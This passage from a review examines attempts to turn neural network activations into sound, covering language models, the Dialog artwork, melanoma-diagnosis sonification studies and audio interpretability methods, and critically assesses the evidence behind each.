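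To find out why, Elhage and colleagues replaced the normalisation with a version that doesn't depend on the axes, but the extremes remained. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' own computations. These models learned just as well, which was evidence against the idea that the axes matter for numerical precision. When all layers shared one rotation, the extremes appeared inside the computations but not in the residual stream. The main remaining suspected cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the axes used to store the weights.

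Later experiments support this explanation. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a language model with 12 million parameters that developed favoured axes under Adam but not under stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every parameter. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect on a small matrix-fitting problem. With the same data and starting point, rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size, while ordinary gradient descent gave the same solution to within rounding error. Swapping axes or flipping their signs did not change Adam's solution.

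Training with Adam can favour the stored axes as a group, but nothing in the algorithm determines which feature ends up on a given coordinate or with which sign. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that their internal coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation. A listener who had learned to recognise one copy by the sound of its raw coordinates would have to start again with the next. McCann found the same between checkpoints of a single training run, so further training could also make what the listener had learned obsolete.

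### Choosing what to play instead

PCA avoids much of this problem because its directions come from the activations. If the hidden states rotate, the components rotate with them, and the scores stay the same. However, the sign of each component is arbitrary, so refitting PCA can turn a rising melody into a falling one. The scores also depend on the reference texts, so components fitted to news articles may miss a difference that matters in computer code. PCA may also miss a direction that varies little but is important to the model.

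Sparse autoencoder features can rotate with the model too, if someone rotates the autoencoder's weights to match. Using the features on a different model is harder. When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one copy of a model to another copy, it rebuilt the activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would have. After McCann fitted a single rotation to one batch of activations, the autoencoder worked nearly as well as it did on its own model. The same method could presumably move a sound code between models, though McCann tested no model larger than 70 million parameters.

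Nalagatla and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the raw coordinates but replacing each number in a model's final hidden state with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Four language models kept 56 to 94 percent of their accuracy at placing the correct next token among their top five guesses. When the researchers shuffled the signs among the coordinates, accuracy dropped to zero.

One of Vigier's mappings gives each of 640 coordinates its own steady tone. The activation's size sets the tone's loudness, and its sign sets the phase (whether the wave starts by going up or down). People can hardly hear the phase of separate steady tones, so the vectors (0.9, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6) would sound almost identical. Listeners can therefore hardly hear the signs, even though the signs may carry most of the content.

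Nalagatla and colleagues treat their results as evidence that single coordinates are meaningful. By checking whether certain coordinates had the expected signs, they could detect all or nearly all of 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions. They could detect at most 11 in models with random weights, so training clearly creates this structure. But signs along random directions are informative too. Two vectors at an angle of 68 degrees, like $v$ and $w$, have opposite signs on about 68/180, or 38 percent, of random directions, so counting disagreements estimates the angle between them in any set of axes. Each concept also involves many coordinates, with a median of 41 in one comparison. Software could count the matching signs and play the total as one tone, since no listener could check 41 notes for the right signs.

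In the same work, Nalagatla and colleagues compared how well sign-based features and sparse autoencoder features classify documents, for example by news topic or language. With one feature, the autoencoder reached 89 percent accuracy and the signs 84 percent. With 50 features, both reached just over 94 percent. A listener can follow only a handful of streams, so the autoencoder's modest advantage with few features matters more for sound than the equal results with 50.

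The simplest choice is to play one direction with a known meaning. Vigier compares a model's hidden states on ten harmful prompts with those on ten harmless ones and takes the main direction of difference, which is meant to show the model's tendency to refuse. The current hidden state's position along that direction sets the intensity of an organ part, so a listener knows what a louder organ is supposed to mean. For a hidden state $h$ and direction $d$, this position is $h \cdot d$, which doesn't change when both rotate. For $v$ and $w$, it is 0.3 in either set of axes. Vigier also plays the difference between a model and a copy with the refusal direction removed, layer by layer. With only ten prompts of each kind, the direction could partly reflect their wording.

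### BERTophon and Dialog

The most fully documented attempt is by the Swiss sound designer Jonas Füllemann. *Dialog* (Füllemann, 2025), his master's thesis at the Zurich University of the Arts, describes two systems. The first, BERTophon, grew out of a two-month residency with AI visualisation researchers at ETH Zurich. A user types several sentences into a web page and explores the sounds made from BERT's hidden states for them.

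Füllemann thought a picture of the hidden states looked like a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency in a sound over time. Converting the picture directly into sound produced unpleasant noise. He then took the 20 strongest coordinates of each token's hidden state and played a sine tone for each, with the frequency set by the coordinate's position in the hidden state. Adding a sharp attack and a three-second decay made each token sound like a bell. He also tried audification and turning each value into a frequency, but returned to the bells, partly because he lacked time and partly because he liked how they sounded.

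In a later version, he applied a Fourier transform to the hidden state before picking the strongest entries. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, so the bell depended on how the values rose and fell along the list. He preferred this version because relationships between tokens seemed clearer. For example, punctuation marks sounded alike in some layers.

The order of coordinates in a hidden state is arbitrary, though, and the Fourier version depends on it. Swapping the second and third numbers of $v$ gives (0.9, 0.1, −0.3, 0.6), which only renumbers the coordinates but changes the strengths of its two waves from 1.20 and 0.70 to 1.30 and 0.10. With the original strongest-index mapping, renumbering gives the coordinates different notes, but two tokens that shared seven notes still share seven. The Fourier version doesn't guarantee this. The punctuation marks may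 still have sounded alike because their hidden states were similar, since nearly identical vectors have nearly identical Fourier transforms, but the original mapping also makes nearly identical vectors sound alike. Füllemann judged the improvement by ear and didn't compare the sounds with measured distances between the hidden states.

*Dialog*, his second system, is a virtual reality piece in which the user talks to a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each token appears as a coloured sphere at a position calculated from its hidden state, and its bell rings. Behind the bells, four synthetic voices play slowly changing chords based on a moving average of recent tokens. Eight summary measures borrowed from audio analysis, such as the centre and spread of a spectrum, set the voices' pitch and intensity. A speech program reads the words aloud, and the user's movements control recordings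 of a cello and a koto, a Japanese string instrument.

Because the model writes one token at a time, Füllemann fixed the scaling in advance, using the first 20 prompts of a public dataset. He also tried UMAP, a standard method for reducing dimensions. He acknowledges that it is more precise than his eight measures, but he kept the measures because they gave more varied chords. The same conversation produces the same notes, because the mapping is systematic and the model by default always picks its most likely next token. However, a mapping chosen for variety can make similar hidden states sound more different than they are.

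### What listeners have reported

No one appears to have run a controlled listening test on a language model's activations. The closest is Füllemann's July 2025 user test of *Dialog*, which he designed to improve the piece. The 13 participants included family members, university colleagues and researchers from the Zurich lab. Some were musicians or game designers, and others came from unrelated fields. Füllemann explained the controls, let participants explore freely, and then interviewed them, in sessions lasting between half an hour and an hour. Eleven participants also filled in a form, using simple cartoon figures to rate how pleasant, exciting and controllable the experience felt.

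The listeners mostly found the experience pleasant and calm and felt in control. Three tried to work out why words clustered together in space, and two tried to make music. Eight paid little attention to the content of the model's replies, most of them because playback was too slow. One exchange could take two to four minutes, since the system also played the model's reasoning token by token. Five felt that the model had a character, and three of them felt sorry for it. Nine didn't notice that their own movements affected the sound.

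None of this measures whether anyone could hear what the model was doing. Participants had no task with a right answer. They also saw the spheres and heard the words along with the bells, so even a correct insight could have come from the spheres or the words. Füllemann later separated the bells from the chords and added faster playback, but didn't test the new version.

He knew both the mapping and the text when he made his own observations. In layer 19 of one model, he noticed that the melody always rose through the notes B, C and D at the end of a sentence. He also heard similar harmonies whenever the model repeated the phrase "no emojis, no extra words", which echoes its instructions. Both observations suggest that the sound preserves some similarity between hidden states. But full stops and repeated phrases are easy to spot in the text, so he learned nothing from the sound that he couldn't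 have learned by reading.

Füllemann similarly concluded that listeners can interpret BERTophon only through similarity and changes in harmony, which "most likely do not lead to a valuable new insight" into the model. He also called the method inefficient, because people can't remember many chords and timbres. He thought *Dialog* was even harder to learn from, since each token depends on the whole conversation, the spoken voice masks the other sounds, and the user's behaviour changes how those sounds are filtered.

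A proper test can be small. *Singing Materials* (2026) reports one in which 26 people heard sounds based on the vibrations of atoms in solids, two materials at a time, and had to identify the stiffer one. They knew that stiffer materials vibrate at higher frequencies, and although nobody had explained the mapping to them, their accuracy was consistently high. Vibrations are easier to turn into sound than hidden states are, because they already have frequencies and the designers only had to shift these into the range of hearing.

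In a similar test for a language model, listeners could hear the sounds of three tokens and pick the two with the most similar hidden states, since software can calculate the right answer. They would have to do better than people who see only the text, because anyone can guess that "cat" and "dog" are alike. The experimenter could also apply the same random rotation to all the hidden states before turning them into sound. If listeners did just as well, the model's own axes would have contributed nothing to what they heard.

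## Can a listener tell what an image classifier has found from the sound of its activations?

Listening is easier to test with an image classifier than with a language model, because the classifier gives each picture one of a few labels and an experimenter can check whether a listener chose the right one. The Tel Aviv dermatologist Avi Dascalu and sonification researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried this with skin cancer. They wanted a doctor to photograph a suspicious mole, send the picture to a neural network and hear what the network had found. People took a listening test, but in the clinical studies a second neural network analyzed most of the sounds.

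### Three ways to play 1,024 activations

In *Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms*, Walker, Rehg and colleagues (2019) started with Inception V2, an image classifier already trained on everyday photographs. They trained it further on 4,361 dermoscopy images, which are magnified pictures of the skin, and 800 ordinary photographs. Each image was labelled melanoma or benign based on a pathology report. The classifier's penultimate layer has 1,024 units. The final layer multiplies their activations by weights and adds up the results to classify the image.

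*Hearing Artificial Intelligence* (Mike Winters, Ankur Kalra and Bruce Walker, 2019) compares three ways of playing that layer. Two of them are Raw, which gives each unit its own pitch, and Type, which puts the whole lesion on a single scale from good to bad. *Dermoscopy Diagnosis Of Cancerous Lesions Utilizing Dual Deep Learning Algorithms* (Dascalu, 2019), a patent application, describes a similar idea, in which the sound depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between benign and malignant.

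The third design, kMeans, compares the new lesion with earlier ones. The k-means algorithm picks some data points at random as centres, assigns each known image's activation vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. The result depends on the starting points, so the team ran the algorithm 100 times and kept the solution with the lowest error. Each centre has its own pitch, and which pitches stand out depends on how close the new lesion is to each centre. Winters, Kalra and Walker used fewer than 20 centres. Dascalu prefers 9 to 12 and sets other sound properties so that malignant lesions sound louder, sharper or more urgent.

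Suppose the layer had only four units. One lesion has weighted activations (activation times weight) of 1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0, and another has 0.5, 0, 0.6 and 0. Both lists add up to 1.1, so the network classifies the two lesions the same way with the same confidence. Suppose k-means has also produced two cluster centres, one for a cluster of mostly malignant lesions at (1.0, −0.2, 0.5, 0) and one for a cluster of mostly benign lesions at (0.1, −0.9, 0.1, −0.3).

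| Design | First lesion | Second lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | notes 1, 2 and 3, with note 1 strongest | notes 1 and 3, almost equal |
| Type | 1.1 on the bad side | 1.1 on the bad side |
| kMeans, distance to malignant centre | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| kMeans, distance to benign centre | 1.26 | 1.14 |

With Type, the two lesions sound identical. Raw gives them different sounds, but many of its 1,024 notes would fuse or mask one another. With kMeans, the malignant centre's pitch dominates both sounds, but less clearly in the second, so a listener might notice that the second lesion is a less typical case.

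### What seven novices could hear

Seven novices took the listening test in sessions divided into blocks, each with 21 training trials and 21 test trials. Winters, Kalra and Walker measured sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that a listener called malignant, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that the listener called benign. On average, the novices were most accurate with a simple design. A trained dermatologist preferred a design that compressed the full layer, as kMeans does. But the novices' performance with kMeans fell with practice, which is a concern because listeners need to learn the code.

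The fall could be due to chance. Someone who guesses on 21 two-way trials will usually get from 6 to 15 right, and seven people are too few to average out much of that variation. The listeners may also have tired, or picked up accidental cues, such as a pitch that happened to go with malignant lesions in one block but not in the next.

The meaning of a high score depends on what the listeners' answers are checked against. If they are checked against the network's own ratings, listeners get credit for repeating its mistakes, and a high score shows only that they can recover those ratings from the sound. Checking the answers against biopsies would make the score look like a measure of diagnosis, but listeners might still only be recovering the network's ratings. Suppose the network rates 95 out of 100 lesions correctly, and a listener who knows nothing about skin identifies its rating from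 the sound every time. That listener would score 100 percent against the network's ratings and 95 percent against the biopsies.

The problem is most obvious with Type, which contains little except the network's classification. To show that listeners can hear more than that, an experimenter would have to include lesions that the network misclassifies, and check whether listeners correct its mistakes more often than they change its correct answers to wrong ones. Without this comparison, the safest interpretation is that when novices succeeded, they were recovering the network's classification.

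*Deep Sensory Substitution* (2020) describes a listening test that used sounds made from the features a face-recognition network computes for photographs. Each participant heard three reference clips, made from photographs of three different people, and sorted eight more clips by which reference they most resembled. The experimenters did not explain what "similar" meant. They discarded about 68 percent of the sets of three people because the network's features did not cleanly separate their photographs. In the remaining sets, the network's grouping matched the true identities, so a correct answer meant that the listener had recovered the network's grouping.

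That is a good way to test whether a sound preserves information, but it leaves out the doubtful cases, which an inspector would most want to hear.

Winters, Kalra and Walker also recommended that a sonification of a network have 10 to 15 dimensions, with 2 to 5 of them prominent. For this classifier, that means compressing the layer by a factor of about 70 to 100. The range of 2 to 5 fits the audible weather report, in which listeners followed five variables at once. But the three melanoma designs differ in much more than their number of dimensions, so seven listeners' scores on them can't show that 12 dimensions work better than 6 or 25. The recommendation is reasonable advice from experienced designers rather than a measured limit.

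### A second network takes over

Walker and colleagues write that "diagnosis-by-ear" succeeded during development, but give no figures. They made listening optional because clinics are noisy and they hoped to increase accuracy. They call the original image classifier System A, and they use System B to mean the sonification together with whatever analyses the sound.

For the laboratory study, they took 482 images, half of them malignant, and made a five-second sound from System A's activations for each. They then trained three networks of their own to classify the sounds. One received the waveform, another a picture of its Fourier transform, and the third a picture of its spectrogram. They trained each network on 386 of the sounds and tested it on the rest.

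The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the classifier received | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image (System A) | 0.976 | 0.965 to 0.987 | not given |
| Waveform | 0.931 | 0.881 to 0.981 | 86.6% |
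| Fourier transform | 0.90 | 0.838 to 0.963 | 82.3% |
| Spectrogram | 0.988 | 0.973 to 1.001 | 92.8% |

Only the spectrogram network had a higher AUC than System A, by 0.012, and the two intervals overlap. The upper end of the spectrogram network's interval is above 1, which is impossible for an AUC. The images came from the database that the team used to build System A, so System A may have been trained on many of them. That would make its activations, and all the sounds based on them, look more informative than they would be for new patients.

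The waveform network was also at a disadvantage because the team shortened its input by averaging every ten successive samples, leaving 4,410 values a second. A signal at that rate can't correctly represent frequencies above about 2,200 hertz, but many malignant sounds stood out because of their components above 3,000 hertz.

The clinical study covered 63 lesions that a dermatologist had already decided to send for biopsy. Walker and colleagues counted 28 of them as skin cancer, but only 13 were melanomas or carcinomas. The other 15 were 14 dysplastic naevi, which are atypical moles that can resemble melanoma, and one atypical Spitz naevus. They included these because doctors remove such moles on suspicion.

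A person did take part in this study's main analysis, by looking at the sound. An expert inspected a spectrogram and called the lesion malignant if it had components above 3,000 hertz, or at least four spikes from a saw-tooth wave, a buzzing sound. This gave the following results:

| Rule for calling a lesion malignant | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| System A does | 50% | 91% |
| System B does | 86% | 69% |
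| Either does | at least 86% | at most 69% |
| Both do | at most 50% | at least 91% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. If doctors act when either system raises an alarm, they can't have fewer false alarms than with System B alone. If they wait for both, they can't catch more cancers than with System A alone.

Yet Walker and colleagues report a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 91 percent for the combined system, and they call this accuracy superhuman. They took the sensitivity from System B and the specificity from System A, but no rule for combining the two systems' verdicts gives both figures. The combined system's predictive values, 88.9 percent each, have the same flaw because they combine the 24 malignant lesions that System B detected with the three benign ones that System A wrongly flagged.

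Used separately, System A classified 46 of the 63 lesions correctly and System B classified 48. System B caught ten more of the malignant lesions but raised eight more false alarms. Lowering System A's threshold would also have caught more malignant lesions and raised more false alarms, perhaps in the same proportion. Walker and colleagues report AUCs of 0.819 and 0.808 for two automatic analyses of the clinical sounds but none for System A on the same patients, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the proportion would have been the same.

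The spectrogram rules have two further problems. The designers used the saw-tooth wave for images that System A had classified as malignant, so an expert who counts its spikes is partly reading System A's verdict. The team also scored the rules on the same 63 lesions it had derived them from, and such rules usually do worse on new lesions. According to Dascalu's patent application, the smartphone's poor loudspeakers changed the results so much that the laboratory rules no longer worked, so the team examined the clinical sounds and redefined malignancy.

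The application gives a small hint of this. After the first 47 biopsies, System B had caught 22 of 24 malignant lesions, and by the end it had caught 24 of 28. If the earlier verdicts stayed the same, it caught only two of the four added later, though four lesions are too few to prove anything.

### The follow-up studies

Dascalu and David (2019), in *Skin cancer detection by deep learning and sound analysis algorithms*, tested whether the system would work with a cheap skin magnifier whose blurry images are hard for doctors to interpret. They photographed the lesions of 73 patients with both the magnifier and a professional dermoscope, turned System A's activations into three-second sounds, and trained a separate network on the sounds from each device. With the magnifier, the AUC was 0.814, sensitivity 91.7 percent and specificity 41.8 percent. With the dermoscope, they were 0.822, 89.5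 percent and 57.8 percent. None of the differences was statistically significant.

All 73 patients had already been referred for biopsy. If the magnifier's rates held for all of them, relying on it would have spared about 18 of the 42 people with benign lesions an operation and missed two or three of the 31 lesions that Dascalu and David counted as cancer. That could be useful, but they chose the best of 21 settings of the trained network, which tends to inflate the result.

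The way they split the data may have inflated it further. They had 133 sound files from the magnifier for 73 lesions, and they describe splitting the samples randomly, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. If they split by file, and a test file came from a lesion with two files, there was roughly an 80 percent chance that the other file was in the training set. The network could then have recognised the lesion instead of diagnosing it. The test set would have held about 27 files, and a confidence interval on the AUC from that many files should be around ten times as wide as the paper's interval of 0.798 to 0.831.

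No person listened for a diagnosis in that study. Dascalu and David left the comparison between human listeners and the algorithm to future work.

Dascalu, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis*, removed the output layers of an image classifier and a sound classifier, joined the two with new layers, and trained the combined network to give a single answer. It had an AUC of 0.911 and an accuracy of 88 percent on 165 dermoscopy images, and an AUC of 0.821 and an accuracy of 75 percent on 198 smartphone photographs of other patients.

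These samples contained far more cancers than benign lesions. A program that called every lesion cancer would have been right on 80 percent of the dermoscopy images and 86 percent of the smartphone photographs, so the merged network was less accurate than that program on the photographs. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because always answering "cancer" would have a specificity of zero, and the AUCs show that the network did learn something. But Dascalu and colleagues report no result for the image classifier alone, so we can't tell whether the sound contributed anything.

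### Can turning activations into sound add accuracy?

Walker and colleagues conclude that a second stage including sonification "significantly improves diagnostic accuracy". A fixed mapping from activations to sound can't add information about the lesion. If $Y$ is the true diagnosis, $h$ the activation vector and $s = F(h)$ the sound, then

$$I(Y; s) \le I(Y; h)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. This is the data processing inequality. A five-second recording at 44,100 samples a second contains 220,500 numbers, over 200 times as many as the layer, but they all follow from the original 1,024 and the mapping.

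The network's final score also follows from the layer, so the same inequality applies to it:

$$I(Y; \text{score}) \le I(Y; h)$$

Neither inequality determines whether the sound or the score contains more information about the diagnosis. In the four-unit example, the two lesions had the same score of 1.1 but sounded different in two of the three designs. If lesions like the second are usually benign, a classifier that receives the kMeans sound can learn to call them benign, while anyone who sees only the score can't tell the two lesions apart. So System B could be more accurate than System A without contradicting information theory.

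The second classifier also gets new training. System A learned mostly from clear melanomas and benign moles, and Walker and colleagues blame this for its low sensitivity in the clinic, where most of the pigmented lesions counted as malignant were dysplastic naevi. A second classifier that trains on clinical examples, or an expert who adjusts rules to fit them, can reinterpret the same activations for the new patients, but this real improvement would come from the clinical examples rather than the sound.

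Two comparisons could isolate the effect of sound. In one, the second network would train directly on the 1,024 activations, with the same examples and labels. The inequality guarantees that the best possible classifier of the activations is at least as good as the best possible classifier of the sounds. But a network with only 386 training examples might do better with a compressed version of the activations. The other comparison would therefore train the network on the distances to the cluster centres, roughly ten numbers for each lesion, without turning them into sound. If the network did as well with those numbers, the benefit would come from the clustering. None of the three clinical papers reports either comparison.

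A neural network can be about as accurate on data converted into sound as on the original data, as one would expect if the sound keeps most of the useful information. *Privacy-preserving With Sonification For Training of Convolutional Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on sounds made from skin lesion images performed about as well as networks trained on the images. The aim was to make patients more willing to share their data, and more of them agreed to do so. The sounds were made from the images, not from a network's activations, so the result does not replicate the work on activations.

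### Funding and replication

Bostel Technologies funded both 2019 clinical studies. Dascalu, Walker and James Rehg owned shares in Bostel, and Dascalu holds the patent on the system. The company also paid five members of the team as consultants. According to the papers, the funder had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

Dascalu was also the only dermatologist in both studies, and in the 2021 study he decided which images to exclude. Pathologists made the final diagnoses, which limits how far his judgement could affect the scores. But only one pathologist examined each biopsy in the study of 63 lesions, and pathologists disagree on about 15 percent of melanoma reports.

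The 2019 papers don't independently replicate each other either. They share a trial registration, and both enrolled patients from 18 December 2017 to August 2018, so most of the 63 patients in the first are probably among the 73 in the second. Each sample includes only two melanomas. Bar-Ilan University's publication record lists 114 citations for the paper by Dascalu and David, but no independent group appears to have repeated the work on activations, with either a second network or human listeners.

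## What can be heard inside networks that process sound?

The input to networks that process sound is already audible, so listeners don't have to learn an invented code, as they did with the one the melanoma team created for skin lesions. Several methods start from an activation deep inside a speech recogniser or music classifier and end with a recording, a filtered recording or a new waveform. People can recognise the voices, instruments and noises in these sounds without training.

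Most of these methods are audio versions of feature visualisation or attribution. They let people hear an input to the network, though several of the inventors call the result sonification. A clip can sound convincing even when the network relied on something else, especially if the software that made the clip was trained to produce natural sound.

### Finding the recordings that excite a unit

The simplest method uses only real recordings. A team at the University of Maryland applied it to Jasper, a speech recogniser whose encoder has ten blocks of five convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the sound, and the responses of one filter over time form a feature map. For each feature map, the team found the 20 half-second segments of speech that produced the strongest response, then counted the words and phonemes (the basic sounds that make up words) in them.

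In shallow layers, the segments tended to share a simple sound, such as the vowel /o/, while in deep layers they shared longer words or combinations of phonemes. Many shallow feature maps also responded to the speaker's voice. The team called a feature map gender-dominated if more than 90 percent of its segments (at least 19 of 20) came from speakers of one gender. Such feature maps became rarer with depth.

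The gender result is hard to explain by chance. If men and women spoke equally often in the recordings and gender made no difference, only about one feature map in 25,000 would pass the threshold. The result about words is weaker because deeper layers receive a longer stretch of sound, so they can respond to longer patterns whether or not those patterns are words. Common words also appear in any collection of speech. The team concluded that deep layers focus on the semantic content of speech, but it measured words and sounds rather than meaning.

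Listening to the top 20 segments also reveals little about how a unit responds to other sounds. A unit that responds most to "five" might respond nearly as strongly to a cough. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) described units in the last hidden layer of two small music classifiers with expressions such as "soft and melodic", then tested each description on new clips that fitted it. They counted a description as confirmed if at least half of those clips drove the unit to 60 percent of its maximum or more. Several units passed. However, they derived "soft" and "melodic" from the same 57 acoustic measurements that the classifiers received as input, so some agreement was likely from the start.

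More recent work retrieves clips for sparse autoencoder features instead of for units. *AR&D* (2026) does this for language models that accept audio, selecting the most and least representative clips for each feature. Software then captions the representative clips and summarises the captions into a name for the feature, without needing a person to listen.

### Building a sound that excites a unit

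Instead of searching for a recording, a program can construct one. It starts with any waveform $x$, measures the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen unit, calculates how a small change to each sample would affect that activation, and changes every sample a little in the direction that increases it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After hundreds of repetitions, the waveform excites the unit strongly. Feature visualisation for images works the same way.

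*Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) generated sounds to activate single units in wav2vec 2.0, a speech network that Facebook trained on 53,000 hours of recordings. The program adjusted each sound to increase one unit's activity at one moment and reduce activity in neighbouring units. Sounds for early units were "faintly speech-like", perhaps phonemes or parts of them. When the program activated a unit for the whole clip, the sound was chaotic, with some repeating elements. These descriptions are one experimenter's impressions and were not checked with a listening test.

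Vincent Herrmann's *Immersions* does the same for music, live. The network learns without labels by picking out the true continuation of a piece among other excerpts. Herrmann trained one copy on about 40 hours of house music and another on 200 hours of classical piano. A simple classifier identified the composer of a piano excerpt 77 percent of the time using the piano network's features, but only 25 percent of the time using the house network's. So the two networks represent the same music quite differently, and the sounds that activate their units should differ too.

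In performance, one four-second clip plays while the program calculates the next. Herrmann can adjust the whole procedure as it runs, using an on-screen interface and a MIDI controller (a hardware panel for controlling music software). He can start from silence, noise or a drum loop. If he starts from a drum loop, the rhythm in the result may come from the loop, and a listener cannot separate it from what the network contributed.

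More generally, optimisation often finds tiny changes to the waveform that excite the unit but people can't hear. To prevent this, Herrmann's program shifts the clip in time, alters its pitch slightly, masks random regions and removes noise during the optimisation. These steps produce more distinct sounds, but they also favour some sounds over others that would excite the unit equally well.

*Immersions* is as much an artwork as a research tool, and Herrmann offers demonstrations but no listening test. Mishra reported one in a 2020 doctoral thesis about networks that detect singing. The answers from 23 online participants supported the observation that synthesised examples had characteristics of the class they were meant to represent. The sounds are therefore more than random noise, but because the network was trained to give the label "contains singing", hearing singing in a clip tells a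 listener little about how the network distinguishes singing from, say, a violin.

### Running a network in reverse

A third approach starts with a real recording and sends one feature map back through the network to the waveform. Researchers first did this with music classifiers and called it auralisation, as *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (2016) describes. Sarthak Yadav, working with Mary Ellen Foster at the University of Glasgow, developed a version for networks that process raw waveforms.

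The main operation is the transposed convolution. Suppose a filter subtracts the second of two neighbouring samples from the first, outputs 0 if the result is negative, and moves along the sound two samples at a time. On the waveform

$$(3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2)$$

it produces the feature map $(2, 0, 0)$. The transposed convolution goes the other way. At the position of each activation it writes a copy of the filter's pattern, $(1, -1)$, multiplied by the activation:

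$$(2, -2, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

The new waveform takes its timing from the recording and its shape from the filter. Unlike the original waveform, it goes below zero.

In a deep network, the procedure repeats this layer by layer. Many networks also shorten the signal by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each short window. The reverse pass approximately undoes this by putting each value back where it was in the original recording and filling the rest of the window with zeros. The positions of these values aren't part of the chosen feature map, so some of the clip's resemblance to the recording comes from the positions rather than the map.

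Yadav (2022), in *Interpreting intermediate feature representations of raw-waveform deep CNNs by sonification*, compared two ways of training a network to recognise sound events: supervised training, which uses labels, and contrastive training, which uses none and instead teaches the network to give similar activations to segments of the same recording and different activations to segments of different recordings. The most striking sonified clips came from layers 3 to 7 of the supervised network but from all depths of the contrastive one, whose deep layers produced clips that were easier to recognise as particular sounds.

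Yadav supported this impression with magnitude-squared coherence, which measures at each frequency how well one signal can be predicted from another by simple filtering:

$$C_{xs}(f) = \frac{|P_{xs}(f)|^2}{P_{xx}(f)\,P_{ss}(f)}$$

$P_{xx}$ and $P_{ss}$ describe the power of the recording and the clip at frequency $f$, and $P_{xs}$ describes what they have in common. The value runs from 0 to 1. The comparison agreed with what Yadav had heard. A plausible reason for the difference is that a network that has to tell individual recordings apart must keep details that a network trained on labels can discard.

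But coherence measures resemblance to the input, so a useless method that always returned the original recording would score a perfect 1. Yadav's other check comes closer to testing what the network uses. He subtracted the clips for a layer from the recordings and tested the network on what was left, and its performance fell drastically.

In the small example, subtraction leaves (1, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2), and the filter no longer responds to any part of it. A fall in accuracy therefore fits the idea that the clips contain what the network needs. Accuracy would also fall if subtraction damaged the recordings, since networks often do badly on sounds unlike those in their training data. Subtracting an equally strong but unrelated sound would show how much of the fall damage causes.

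### Keeping the parts that mattered

Attribution starts from the network's decision instead of one of its units. To make an attribution map audible, a program turns down the parts of the recording with low influence scores. The parts are usually the cells of a spectrogram, one for each frequency at each moment:

$$s = \text{STFT}^{-1}(M \odot X)$$

$X$ is the spectrogram, $M$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, $\odot$ multiplies them cell by cell, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a waveform. If three frequency bands have strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the mask values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the listener hears the first band at 0.72, the second at 0.05 and the third not at all.

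One way to calculate the scores is layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the output among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. In the two-pixel network, the first picture's output of 0.4 consists of 0.7 from unit 1 and −0.3 from unit 3. The basic version of the method passes these back to give the left pixel a score of 0.45 and the right pixel −0.3. The remaining 0.25 comes from the constant in unit 3, so it isn't assigned to either pixel.

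The researchers who created AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits, applied this method to networks that identify the digit or the speaker's sex. Das and Hitzler credit them with proposing audible heatmaps, which let a person listen to the relevant parts of a recording instead of looking at them. The AudioMNIST team used the relevance scores to form hypotheses about what the networks relied on, then systematically altered the recordings to test whether the outputs changed as predicted. This test matters because an attribution map alone is only a hypothesis about the network.

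The team also ran a user study, in which people interpreted audible explanations better than visual ones. This supports the argument in *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that pictures are a less intuitive way to explain decisions about sound. Nearly everyone can recognise a spoken digit, but reading a spectrogram takes practice, so the advantage should be smaller for phoneticians or sound engineers.

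Listeners learn more about the network from an audible explanation when the network gets the recording wrong. If the network correctly identifies a "seven" and the filtered clip still sounds like "seven", anyone can guess the network's answer by recognizing the word. If it labels a "five" as "nine", a useful explanation should help listeners predict "nine", even though the speaker said "five".

Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Acoustic Scene Classification*, used two attribution methods from image research to filter recordings for a network that identifies what type of place a recording comes from. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their influence on the network's answer, which gives a coarse map. Guided backpropagation traces influence back to individual cells of the input, which gives a finer map. They published five examples, each with the original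 and both filtered versions. They describe the results as interpretable by ear, but a filtered recording can be easy to interpret even if the filter kept the wrong parts.

A direct check is to give the filtered clip back to the network. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) builds this check into its method by training a second network to produce masks for which the classifier makes the same decision on the retained sound but not on the removed sound. These masks scored higher than several older methods on most measures of faithfulness, including on sounds unlike the training data, and users preferred them on average. But people may prefer a clip because it is clean, so their preference does not show that the mask is faithful.

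Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSep*, point out that even with this kind of training, the classifier may not make the same prediction when given only the explanation. Their security monitoring system instead starts by splitting a recording into normal and anomalous sound, then uses the average power of the anomalous part as the alarm score. A guard who plays that part hears the exact waveform that set off the alarm.

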